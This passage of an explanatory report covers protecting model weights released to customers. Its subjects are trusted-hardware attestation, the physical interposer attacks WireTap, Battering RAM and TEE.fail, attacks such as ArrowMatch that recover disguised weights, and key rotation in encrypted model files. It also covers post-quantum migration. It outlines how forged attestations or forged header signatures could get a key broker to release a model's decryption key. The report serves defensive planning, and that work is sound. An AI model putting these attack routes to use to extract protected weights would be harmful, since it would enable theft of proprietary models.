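The second part of the argument depends on what the open models can do. If a free model is just as capable and its safeguards are just as easy to remove, a leaked model adds little to the risk of misuse. That is probably true of most models below the frontier, but not of a leading model in the months before open ones catch up. Casper and colleagues note that several developers have reported their best models approaching critical levels of risk. A comparable open model also doesn't replace one that a company has fine-tuned on private data. Medical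 records extracted from such a model would remain sensitive long after the model is obsolete.

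## How far can protection based on trusted hardware be repaired after a break?

Unlike a TaylorMLP file, a model protected by trusted hardware needs a decryption key, and someone other than the customer can decide which machines get it. After learning of a flaw, the developer can replace keys, ask customers to update their machines, and refuse keys to machines that still have the flaw. These repairs work for many flaws, but not for the physical attacks that researchers published in 2025. None of these repairs can recover weights that someone has already copied.

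### From an encrypted file to a running model

NVIDIA's reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' premises, which NVIDIA last updated in June 2026, covers a complete deployment. The model provider supplies the model, a platform operator (often the customer) runs the servers, and a key broker controls the decryption key. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out a sequence that can be condensed into six steps:

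1. The provider signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and sets the conditions for releasing the key.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the processor keeps encrypted, and measures the software it loads.
3. The virtual machine gets a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and returns it with signed evidence about the processor, the GPU, the software and the security settings.
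4. An attestation service compares the evidence with a list of accepted values.
5. If everything matches, the broker sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing an old response. In step 4, the service rejects machines with unexpected firmware (the low-level software built into hardware), disabled security features or revoked certificates. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the operator can run the service but can't read the model or the customer's requests.

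The GPU does most of the computation, but its protection depends on the processor. According to an ACM Queue article on NVIDIA's H100 chip, the design needs a confidential virtual machine on the processor, created with either AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. SGX, an older Intel technology, protects a smaller area, called an enclave, inside an ordinary program. Intel recommends checking the processor and GPU together, because the processor's protected environment establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data passing between them.

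Companies already sell this arrangement. On 27 October 2025, Fortanix announced a ready-made platform with NVIDIA in which a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys, controls when the keys are released. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a validated Fortanix configuration with RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs and AMD's SEV-SNP. The speech company Deepgram, one of the users in NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, works with Fortanix to keep its model weights encrypted on regulated customers' premises. Dell and SpaceXAI also use NVIDIA's technology to protect models on premises.

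### Three physical attacks

The day after Fortanix's announcement, Intel acknowledged TEE.fail, the last of three physical attacks on trusted hardware that researchers published in autumn 2025. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory to hide it from anyone watching the connection, but the affected chips encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can recognise repeated values and sometimes work out what they are.

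| Attack | Affected technology | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | A key for signing attestations |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | The ability to read and change SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD-protected virtual machine |

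The Hacker News (2025) reported that WireTap extracted an attestation key from a machine that was still listed as fully trusted in Intel's system. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* put the time needed at 45 minutes. Battering RAM both watches memory traffic and redirects some of it, which lets the attacker change protected data. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed it with British colleagues, and the university gave the cost of the device.

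TEE.fail matters most for new model deployments because it works on current servers. In a conference poster on *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work put the cost of the equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts and say a hobbyist could do the same. The attacker also needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a customer who runs a model on their own premises has both.

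An attestation key can be more valuable than one machine's secrets because its holder can sign evidence that an unprotected computer is genuine and fully updated. Chuang and colleagues combined a forged Intel attestation with a real NVIDIA attestation from a different computer, which let them run GPU workloads without any hardware protection and still pass NVIDIA's check.

The researchers tested this attack on a tool for hosping programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, and did not try to steal a proprietary model. But a broker that accepted the same evidence would send the model's key to a computer the attacker fully controls. The attacker could then decrypt the entire model without reading it out of memory piece by piece.

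The results for AMD were narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a standard encryption library inside a protected virtual machine, which shows that AMD's protection can leak secrets to someone with access to the memory. But their poster doesn't report forging an AMD attestation, which would be the easiest way to steal a model from the AMD-based configuration that NVIDIA validated for Fortanix.

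Weights can also leak without a forged attestation. A timeline of hardware flaws published on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

### How the chipmakers replied

Intel responded to the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks by saying, as it had in 2021, that its memory encryption offers only limited protection against physical attackers. It therefore had no plans to give the attacks a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. In its *TEE.fail* announcement (2025), Intel kept that position but confirmed that the new attack extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6. AMD also considers such attacks out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations.

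Intel suggested two partial measures. Some newer Xeon processors have an optional mode that checks whether anyone has altered the contents of memory, which helps against Battering RAM. Intel doesn't claim that this mode stops attacks like TEE.fail, which only observe memory without altering it. Server owners can also use certificates to show which machines they control, so others can judge how well those machines are guarded.

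NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* gives examples of risks that the design does not cover, including bugs in applications and operators who shut the service down. The examples do not include physical tampering. Elsewhere, NVIDIA promises "absolute IP protection from the host", which is too strong if the host's owner can open the server and attach an interposer. The AI company Cohere is more cautious about its own service. Its *Security Model* lists attacks that need deep physical access as a risk that the design does not fully eliminate.

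Intel and AMD's position is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where the operator's guards and locked cages keep strangers away from the servers. It's much less useful to a model developer, because the customer guarding the server is the party the developer wants to keep out. Most hospitals and banks would never attach an interposer to a server, but a developer with hundreds of customers has to worry about the least trustworthy of them, and about every employee with access to their server rooms.

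### What can change on a chip already sold

The memory encryption in these chips is part of the hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update to its microcode, the replaceable instructions inside a processor, could change the encryption engine in current chips. The researchers expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Intel used weaker encryption in its server chips so that they could protect much more memory. Its earlier consumer chips had stronger protection but supported at most 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server design was meant to support 1 TB. Even a fairly small model like Llama-3-8B takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, which is more than the older design could hold.

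| Part | Can it change after sale? | What remains at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Processor microcode and GPU firmware | Yes, through updates | Machines whose owners don't install them |
| Attestation keys | Yes, usually with an update | New keys, if the same physical attack still works |
| The broker's list of accepted machines | Yes, whenever its operator chooses | Keys already released |
| The memory encryption engine | No | Every machine with that chip |

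Updates themselves also have to be secure. Unmitigated Risk lists a flaw that Google found in early 2025 in how AMD processors verified microcode, which an attacker could use to load malicious microcode on a machine that used SEV-SNP. Customers might also try to bring back an old flaw by reinstalling old firmware. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that servers with its Hopper GPUs don't support downgrading to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier after an upgrade to 1.8.0 or later.

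Changing the broker's list is the only one of these repairs that reduces the risk from TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only machines in verified locations, or only particular processors known to be in physically secure places. Several blockchain projects are introducing both measures. A location check works well for a model in a trusted cloud data centre, but on a customer's premises it only confirms that the customer has the server. A list of particular processors is more useful there, because it can stop a stranger from obtaining the model by buying a server and extracting its attestation key. The developer still has to trust every customer whose processors are listed, but knows whom to investigate or sue.

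### How a chipmaker restores trust

Intel has a standard procedure, called TCB recovery, for flaws that an update can fix. The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold. *SGX.Fail* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, 2024) studied how the procedure worked in practice for SGX.

Intel writes a microcode update, which computer and motherboard manufacturers include in an update to the BIOS, the software that starts the machine. After the owner installs the update and restarts, the processor can derive new keys from a higher security version number. A machine with the old microcode can't derive those keys, and Intel's attestation service can mark it as out of date. Each company that relies on attestation decides whether to keep accepting such machines.

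Van Schaik and colleagues studied six manufacturers' BIOS updates for six flaws from 2018 to 2020. They identified about 5,300 updates that were the first to fix one of these flaws on a particular product. At the median manufacturer, half of the products had an update within 52 days of the flaw becoming public. HP reached that point in 25 days and Lenovo in 125.

These figures show only when updates became available, and customers would have taken longer to install them. Installing a BIOS update is usually a manual job, and a failed update can damage the motherboard. The researchers couldn't measure how many people installed the updates. They also assumed that every product that could get an update had one by the end of the study.

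Operating systems can deliver fixes faster. Microsoft released Windows updates for three of the six flaws within a week and for the others within 83 days. But these updates loaded too late during startup to restore a machine's trusted status. Intel has since introduced a way for operating systems to restore that status on platforms that use its newer attestation system.

The delay forces developers to choose between security and keeping customers. Refusing every machine without an update would have excluded half of the median manufacturer's product range for 52 days. A developer who accepted those machines could keep serving everyone, but would be sending keys to machines with a publicly known flaw.

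Sometimes even a strict developer gets no warning from attestation. Intel disclosed two related groups of flaws in August 2022 and planned to complete recovery by March 2023. Two months after the disclosure, affected machines still had trusted status. After Van Schaik and colleagues contacted Intel, it moved the date up to November 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

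The researchers used that gap to attack the Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private. Every participating computer stored the same master secret. The researchers registered a server that had one of the vulnerable chips and extracted the secret, which would have let them decrypt every private transaction on the network.

The network responded by blocking vulnerable machines and switching to a new secret. This protected later transactions against that flaw, but the researchers warned everyone to treat earlier ones as exposed. Three years later, TEE.fail extracted the network's master key again, this time with an interposer. Replacing the secret had repaired the damage from a software-based attack, but it couldn't change how the chips encrypted memory.

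A model developer can refuse keys without waiting for the chipmaker. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes an emergency shutdown of key release in the operator runbook. NVIDIA can also revoke attestation results, and its terms require customers to tell their own users how to fix any resulting problem. Customers may store results for a while, according to the terms, so a revocation may not take effect everywhere at once. A machine that already has the model's key can keep using it until something forces it to stop, such as the contact requirement on Google's connected Gemini servers.

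### Models split between protected and ordinary hardware

Phones and ordinary PCs often have a small trusted execution environment but no protected GPU. Running an entire language model inside that environment can be up to 50 times slower, so researchers have tried to split the work. Early designs such as DarkneTZ, which Zhou and colleagues describe, protected some layers and left the weights of the others exposed. Later designs disguise the exposed weights.

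Shuffling and rescaling leave the direction of each column unchanged. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used this fact before Zhou and colleagues did. Its attack, ArrowMatch, matches the disguised columns to those of a public model, then corrects their lengths with a small amount of training.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on five disguises, using four models and seven datasets. It recovered the private weights with over 98 percent accuracy. A substitute model built from the recovered weights performed 1.67 times as well as one built without access to the weights. A substitute built from unprotected weights performed 1.70 times as well, so the disguises gave almost no protection against this attack. The models included BERT and GPT-2, which are much smaller than current commercial language models.

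The same paper introduced ArrowCloak, the scheme that *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* broke in August 2026. ArrowCloak adds a secret pattern to the columns to change their directions. On an Intel SGX machine, it ran 2.83 times faster than a setup that kept the whole model in the protected area.

Developers can replace a broken disguise without new hardware, since it is only a calculation on the weights. But the old disguised weights were already on the user's ordinary GPU, and anyone who saved a copy can use the new attack on it.

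*Amulet: Fast TEE-Shielded Inference for On-Device Model Protection* (2025), unrelated to the defence-testing library of the same name, presents a newer scheme that has provable security for the entire model and needs only two exchanges with the protected area per answer. The scheme still depends on the hardware's secrets not leaking.

Wang and colleagues left protected GPUs out of their study because few were commercially available. Availability is now less of an obstacle in data centres, since NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list its architecture for confidential containers as generally available. A developer who can require servers with protected GPUs doesn't need to leave disguised weights on an unprotected GPU.

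### What happened with film discs

Film studios have faced the same problem for longer. They sell encrypted discs to people who own the players. Blu-ray discs use the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Each licensed player has its own set of keys, and each disc carries a block of data that approved players can use to decrypt the film.

If someone extracts a player's keys, the disc makers can revoke that player by leaving it out of the block on future discs. For example, if there are eight players and somebody publishes the keys of player 3, new discs can carry a block that works only for the other seven. Discs already in shops and homes still have the old block, so the published keys will always open them.

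The studios do use this power. Van Schaik and colleagues found that 45 players using the newer version of AACS, for Ultra HD discs, lost access between versions 61 and 70 of the block. Between versions 70 and 72, a single revocation covered another 1,000 players.

On PCs, the system also depended on Intel's hardware. CyberLink's PowerDVD, the only licensed program for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a computer, used SGX to protect the disc keys. CyberLink couldn't expect many of its users to install BIOS updates, so it accepted machines that Intel had marked as out of date. Van Schaik and colleagues took attestation keys from one such machine and used them to get disc keys from CyberLink's server. They could then play a protected disc on a Linux computer without SGX. They concluded that the AACS design seemed sound, but that relying on SGX had defeated it.

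They recommended giving small groups of PowerDVD users different keys, so that CyberLink could revoke a leaked key without cutting off everyone else. This would protect later films, but not those already on sale.

Intel then dropped SGX from its consumer processors. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) reported that the datasheets for eleventh- and twelfth-generation Core desktop processors listed it as deprecated. Intel confirms that computers with these or newer Core processors can't play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs because they lack SGX. TechPowerUp (2022) explained that CyberLink couldn't switch PowerDVD to another form of protection because it didn't control the disc protection rules. People who bought a new computer couldn't play their existing discs on it, although they could still use an older PC or a dedicated player.

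A model developer who writes the release rules has more freedom than CyberLink had. If a chipmaker drops one technology, the developer can prepare the software for another and tell the broker to accept it. A developer who depends on a single chipmaker and has no access to the broker's rules could end up in CyberLink's position.

### Which weights a repair protects

Suppose a developer releases a model in January, and researchers publish an attack in April. By June, customers have installed a fix and the broker refuses any machine without it. In September, the developer releases a second model, trained from scratch.

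| Weights | Protection after the repair |
|---|---|
| First model, on a machine that received the key before June | The customer may already have extracted the weights |
| First model, on a machine that first received the key after June | Safe from the old attack on that machine, but an earlier customer may have leaked the same weights |
| Second model | Safe from the old attack |
| Either model, on a chip vulnerable to TEE.fail | Still exposed to a customer with an interposer |

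The first row can include customers who did nothing wrong before June. Van Schaik and colleagues warn that attackers can often break into an enclave after it has finished running. Secret Network computers stored the master secret on disk, encrypted with a key tied to the processor. Someone who kept that disk could recover the secret once a new processor flaw was found, even if the machine had been fully up to date when it received the secret.

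Developers can reduce this risk by not leaving the model's key on the customer's machine. In NVIDIA's sequence, the virtual machine requests the key from the broker when it starts, so the disk needs to hold only the encrypted model. If the customer's hardware is found to be flawed, the broker can refuse the next request. The encrypted copy then stays unreadable if its key has never leaked. No repair can do this for a TaylorMLP file.

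## Which parts of a protected model file can be replaced after release?

A key broker can lock an encrypted model by withholding its key, but sometimes the key itself, or the algorithm that uses it, has to change. Cryptographers call the ability to make such changes crypto-agility. Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025), in a NIST white paper last updated in June 2026, define it as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt cryptographic algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. The keys of an encrypted model file are easy to replace, but changing its cipher takes more work, and some of the hardware that checks the file may never change.

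### How cryptographers replace an algorithm

In an agile system, each message or file carries a short code identifying the algorithm that protects it, so software can handle old and new algorithms side by side. Without these identifiers, designers have to issue a new version of the whole protocol to change one algorithm. Some protocols identify each algorithm separately, while others assign a code to each permitted combination. With four key-exchange methods, three signature algorithms and five ciphers, a protocol needs 12 codes to identify each algorithm separately, or 60 to cover every combination.

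Two computers then negotiate by comparing lists of the options they support and choosing one they share. In a downgrade attack, someone alters the lists in transit, deleting the strong options so that only a weak one remains. Protocols prevent this by checking that nobody has tampered with the negotiation. Barker and colleagues warn that a protocol with only one algorithm for that check will have a serious problem if the algorithm breaks.

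Standards bodies also set dates after which people should stop using an algorithm. For example, NIST set the end of 2023 as the deadline to stop encrypting with three-key Triple DES, an old cipher. Administrators may still allow decryption after such a date so people can open files they encrypted earlier.

Even with these tools, replacing an algorithm can take decades. NIST introduced Triple DES in 1999 as a stopgap because the original DES key was short enough to guess. The intended replacement, AES, was ready in 2001, but NIST didn't fully disallow Triple DES until 2024. Researchers found a weakness in the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, and NIST recommends abandoning it completely by the end of 2030. Barker and colleagues attribute such delays partly to systems that weren't designed for change, and partly to administrators who don't want to cut off users with older software.

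Most of these methods suit live connections, where two computers can choose a better algorithm the next time they communicate. With a model file, the developer chooses the cipher before release, and every copy keeps it until somebody replaces the file. Barker and colleagues say that organisations need a way to handle stored data when its encryption algorithm is replaced, but they don't prescribe one.

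### Inside a CryptoTensors file

CryptoTensors, the encrypted format that Zhu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, shows which parts of a model file a developer could replace. It extends Safetensors, a widely used format from Hugging Face. A Safetensors file has a header, which lists each tensor's name, shape and position, and a body, which contains their values.

CryptoTensors encrypts the body but leaves the header readable, so that software can find one tensor without decrypting the rest. Each tensor has its own randomly generated key. A master key encrypts all the tensor keys, and the header stores the encrypted keys. This technique, called key wrapping, lets a customer open hundreds of tensors with one master key.

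The header also specifies where to get the master key and contains two access policies. The program that loads the model checks the local policy, and the key broker checks the remote one. The developer signs the header so that any change to the policies or the wrapped keys will be detected.

A customer's computer opens the file in five steps:

1. The loader checks the header's signature.
2. It checks whether the computer meets the local policy.
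3. It sends the header to the broker, with evidence about the computer.
4. The broker checks the signature and the remote policy, then returns the master key.
5. The loader unwraps each tensor's key when it needs that tensor, decrypts the tensor, and keeps the result in memory.

### Changing one part at a time

Zhu and colleagues don't discuss changing any of these parts after release, but most of the consequences are clear from their design. The table applies that design to Qwen3-8B, one of the models they tested, which has 399 tensors and takes up about 16 GB.

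| What changes | What the developer rewrites | Where the old version still works |
|---|---|---|
| Master key | 399 wrapped keys and the signature | With anyone who kept the old master key |
| Cipher for the weights | The whole 16 GB body and the header | With anyone who has the old file and its key |
| Signature algorithm | The signature and the details of the signing key | With loaders and brokers that accept the old algorithm |
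| Access policy | The policy and the signature | With brokers that accept the old header |

Changing the master key takes very little work. The developer unwraps the 399 tensor keys with the old master key, wraps them with a new one, and signs the header again. Encryption adds only about 99 KB to this model's header. The body doesn't change, so customers can keep the 16 GB they already have and download a new header.

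Changing the cipher means encrypting the body again, which still takes little computing time. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, encrypting and saving the whole model took 38 seconds, compared with 24 seconds to save it without encryption. Delivering the new file is the greater burden. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, a customer would need more than 20 minutes to download it, but less than a hundredth of a second to download a new header. For 500 customers, the developer would have to send 8 TB instead of about 50 MB.

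A new signature algorithm usually makes the header larger. Barker and colleagues give the size of a signature from ML-DSA, one of the new algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, as 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for the Ed25519 signatures that Zhu and colleagues tested. The difference can matter on a busy network but is trivial in a 16 GB file with one signature. It is harder to ensure that every loader and broker can check the new signature and rejects the old one.

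The broker needs its own list of trusted keys and algorithms because it can't rely on the header alone. If it accepted whichever algorithm the header specified, an attacker could specify a broken one, as in a downgrade attack. The header also specifies where to find the key for checking its signature, so a broker that used any key it was pointed to might accept a header signed by anyone.

Policies have a similar problem. If a developer learns of a hardware flaw and writes a stricter policy that excludes machines without the fix, a customer who kept the old header can still send it to the broker. Its signature is valid, and its policy still allows the vulnerable machine. The developer can prevent this by changing the master key at the same time and telling the broker to stop releasing the old key, which the old header needs. A broker with its own rules could also refuse the machine, whatever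 the header allowed.

### The cost of loading an encrypted model

Customers wait longer each time they load an encrypted model. PyTorch, a common machine learning framework, took 0.4 seconds to read all of Qwen3-8B's tensors into memory from an ordinary file and 24.7 seconds from an encrypted one. Peak memory use also roughly tripled.

Encryption increased loading time from 4.6 to 25.6 seconds in Hugging Face's Transformers library, and from 1.7 to 27.1 seconds in vLLM, another popular program for running models. Once loaded, the model generated text at almost the same speed as without encryption. A 25-second delay would hardly matter on a server that runs for weeks, but it would be annoying in an app that someone opens ten times a day.

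Little of the delay comes from the cipher. When Zhu and colleagues timed the loading of one large tensor, decryption took 13.5 percent of the time. Copying data and converting it for use in Python took nearly all the rest. A replacement cipher that was half as fast would make loading only about 14 percent slower. Zhu and colleagues think they can reduce the copying, so encryption will probably add less delay in the long term than it does now.

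### What a new master key can't undo

Wrapping the tensor keys again doesn't change them. Suppose a tensor's key, K, is wrapped with the old master key M₁ in the old header and with a new master key M₂ in the new header. Anyone with the old header and M₁ can still recover K, and K also decrypts that tensor in the new file because the body hasn't changed.

The change affects only customers who haven't saved M₁. If the broker stops releasing M₁, a customer who downloaded the old file but never requested the key can't open the file. A customer whose software discards the key at shutdown can't reopen the file either, unless they get the new header and the broker approves their next request.

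Encrypting the body again with new tensor keys would stop the old keys from opening the new file, but if the weights are the same, anyone who can open the old file can already read them. New tensor keys matter when the developer releases a successor, because anyone who has the old keys could read the successor's weights if those keys were reused. CryptoTensors avoids this by generating random keys whenever it encrypts a model.

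Changing the keys cannot protect weights already decrypted in a customer's memory unless trusted hardware guards that memory. Whoever controls the computer can change the loader to ignore the local policy or save the master key. The broker's policy is harder to bypass because the broker runs elsewhere, but that policy can only affect future requests.

### Schemes with nothing to rotate

TaylorMLP has no key to change. Republishing the model with a different number of coefficients would not fix the flaw, so a repair requires a new way of disguising the weights.

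Training can also build a key into the weights, such as a watermark's secret trigger queries. If the queries leak, the owner has to train the model to respond to new ones, and copies already released will still respond only to the old ones. A developer could train a model to work properly only when the prompt contains a password. To change the password, the developer would have to retrain the model, perhaps with some loss of quality, and test whether it still responded to the old one. Retraining could slightly change every tensor, so customers would probably have to download the whole model again.

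In an encrypted file, the key is separate from what the model has learned, so the developer of Qwen3-8B could replace a master key by rewriting less than 100 KB, without training the model or risking its accuracy.

### The warnings of late 2026

Encrypted files still depend on other algorithms, and in late 2026 some of those looked less secure. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers reporting results about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, that an internal Claude model had found. NIST based two of its new standards for resisting quantum computers on lattice problems. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key and ML-DSA to create digital signatures.

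One paper described a new quantum attack on some of these problems. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reported that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers reviewed the attack and concluded that, at the sizes used in the standards, it would need far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. The new attack is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses, according to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

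On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices issued a more serious warning. They said in a joint statement that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that make some of today's cryptography less secure, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant algorithms.

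Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, explains that this warning concerned findings the companies had disclosed privately, separate from the Anthropic papers that many people took it to be about. The government hasn't named the affected algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's wording that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Elliptic curves are the mathematical basis of many older signature and key-exchange methods. Mozilla, in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, similarly understood, also without being told the details, that somebody had made a substantial advance, using ordinary computers, against at least one widely used public-key system.

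On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its new standards, and it urged organisations to move to them much faster. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST plans to retire older algorithms sooner but gave no dates.

Browser makers acted sooner. Google announced that after 15 March, Chrome would show a full-page warning on websites whose certificates use P-256, one of the elliptic curves on Valsorda's list. *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that a little more than half of the certificates issued in the previous month contained a P-256 key. A browser maker can set a deadline of a few months because it controls the browser and websites can replace their certificates, but a developer has no such control over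 a model file on somebody else's disk.

### Why the encrypted weights are less exposed

All of these events concern public-key cryptography, which uses a pair of related keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the other private. An attacker who finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problem connecting the two can calculate the private key from the public one.

CryptoTensors encrypts weights with AES, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt, so an attacker has no public key to start from. Nobody knows a practical shortcut for finding a 256-bit AES key. A quantum computer could search for it in about 2¹²⁸ steps, instead of the 2²⁵⁶ guesses an ordinary search might need. At a billion billion steps per second, that would still take about 11 trillion years. NIST's plan for moving to quantum-resistant algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner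 and colleagues, 2026), therefore covers signatures and key establishment.

So these discoveries probably don't require a developer to encrypt 16 GB again. But strong encryption doesn't help if an attacker can get the key another way, and a protected model release relies on public-key cryptography in at least three places.

| Where it is used | What an attacker could do if it broke | How the developer could replace it |
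|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the master key | Read the key from a recorded connection | Update the software at both ends |
| The header's signature | Write a new policy and sign it as the developer | Sign again and reject old signatures |
| Attestation | Make an unprotected computer look genuine | Use a chip update if one exists, or new hardware |

Key delivery is the most urgent part to secure because a later fix can't protect earlier deliveries. With trusted hardware, the broker sends the master key into the protected area, where the customer shouldn't be able to read it. But the key usually travels over the customer's network, so a customer who recorded the connection could get the key without attacking the chip once somebody broke the key exchange.

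It's also the easiest of the three to change, because the loader and the broker communicate directly and can negotiate a new method once both have suitable software. The NSA says that changing server settings often reduces risk immediately, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. Browsers have already made much of this change. When Mozilla responded to the NSA's warning, 52 percent of the secure connections Firefox started used quantum-resistant encryption.

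### What a forged signature could do

Valsorda lists Ed25519, the signature algorithm in Zhu and colleagues' tests, among the curves that may be weaker than people thought. Although a signature doesn't hide anything, breaking it could still be serious in CryptoTensors, because the broker relies on the signature when it decides whether to release the master key.

Suppose an attacker downloads an encrypted model and calculates the developer's private signing key. The attacker rewrites the remote policy to accept any computer, leaves the wrapped keys as they are, and signs the new header. A broker that follows the policy in the header will accept the signature and send the master key. The attacker can then decrypt the model without breaking AES.

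A broker with its own rules about customers and hardware would be harder to fool. The attack may also be too expensive for most criminals. Mozilla is working on the assumption that well-resourced governments may now be able to break at least one widely used system, which it calls an "immediate but narrow threat". A government might do this to get the weights of a leading AI model, but probably not for a small company's customer-service model.

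Unlike a recorded key exchange, a forged signature is useful only while somebody accepts it. If the developer switches to ML-DSA and the broker stops accepting Ed25519 signatures before an attacker can forge one, later forgeries will be rejected. Accepting both during the switch keeps old customers connected, but the broker would also accept forged Ed25519 signatures during that time.

CryptoTensors seems well suited to this change. The developer chooses the signature algorithm when saving the file, and the header includes a version number so that the format can develop. It describes its keys in JSON Web Key, a general web standard that isn't tied to one algorithm. However, a new algorithm isn't much help until the loader and broker have code to check its signatures, and Zhu and colleagues tested only Ed25519.

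A model developer that moves to ML-DSA may have to change algorithms again, because a much better version of the lattice attack could put both ML-DSA signatures and ML-KEM key delivery at risk. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* notes that the attack doesn't affect SLH-DSA, a signature method based on hash functions. The panel that reviewed Anthropic's results recommended combining algorithms with different mathematical foundations. A developer could do this by signing the header with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and requiring both signatures to be valid. The extra signature would add very little to the size of a 16 GB file.

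### Algorithms fixed in hardware

A server also uses signatures to check its own software. When it starts, a component called the hardware root of trust checks the signature on the first software to load, and all later checks depend on this component. An attacker who forged that signature might be able to load altered firmware that the rest of the system would trust.

This check can be impossible to update. Barker and colleagues explain that the public key and the program that verifies the signature are part of the boot code, which stays the same for the life of the device. Designers make it permanent so that an attacker can't replace it, but this also prevents the owner from replacing a broken algorithm. Other cryptographic functions built into a chip can't be replaced either, except on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits people can reconfigure after buying it.

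The NSA raised the same problem in its December guidance. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device’s operational lifetime". MeriTalk's report on the guidance describes these parts as "difficult or impossible to update". The NSA warned that buyers who ignore this could have to pay for new hardware, and it wants them to make sure that new systems have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms.

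US government buying rules require new equipment for national security systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The rule doesn't apply to an ordinary hospital or bank that runs a protected model. A developer could set a similar requirement for customers' servers, but customers who have just bought expensive machines are unlikely to welcome it.

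The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring older systems that their owners can't fix right away, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. This can keep outsiders away from a vulnerable server, but it does much less for a model developer, whose main worry is the customer. If the chip can't use a new algorithm, the developer can tell the broker to stop sending keys to the chip, and the customer will need another server to keep using the model.

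## How can a developer plan a release for the day its protection is broken?

The most important part of the plan is deciding, before releasing anything, whether the protection scheme is enough. That depends on what would happen if everyone had the original weights. A breakable scheme may still be worth using if the result would be lost sales. But if the result would be serious harm that nobody could undo, the developer shouldn't rely only on a scheme they can't replace on released copies.

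Planning for a break matters more the longer the protection has to last. If a scheme had a 2 percent chance of breaking each month (an invented figure), the chance of a break would be 22 percent over one year and 70 percent over five. A developer might accept a 22 percent risk for a model that loses its commercial value within a year, but a 70 percent risk would be hard to justify for a model that stays dangerous for five years.

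The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI applies similar reasoning. Developers of the most advanced models can sign it to help them comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories will release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable with a safety margin. That margin has to allow for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

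To judge that risk, developers have to test the model without its protection, as an attacker would have it. The UK AI Security Institute considers such full-access audits one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with filtering the training data. OpenAI published a separate paper on hostile fine-tuning of its open model gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues reviewed ten widely downloaded model families, and OpenAI was the only developer to report this kind of test.

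### What the four design principles would have caught

Yang and colleagues end their paper on TaylorMLP with four principles for future schemes: clear security goals, provable security, offensive evaluation and compatibility. Applying three of them could have exposed TaylorMLP's flaw before anyone used the scheme.

Clear goals would have corrected the original tests. Yang and colleagues want designers to specify who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. TaylorMLP's designers simulated an attacker who discarded the released coefficients. Every user receives those coefficients, so a written definition of the attacker would have had to include them.

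A security proof must state which mathematical problem it assumes is hard to solve. To write one for TaylorMLP, its designers would have had to name the problem that stops a user from recovering the weights from the coefficients, and they would probably have noticed that no such problem existed.

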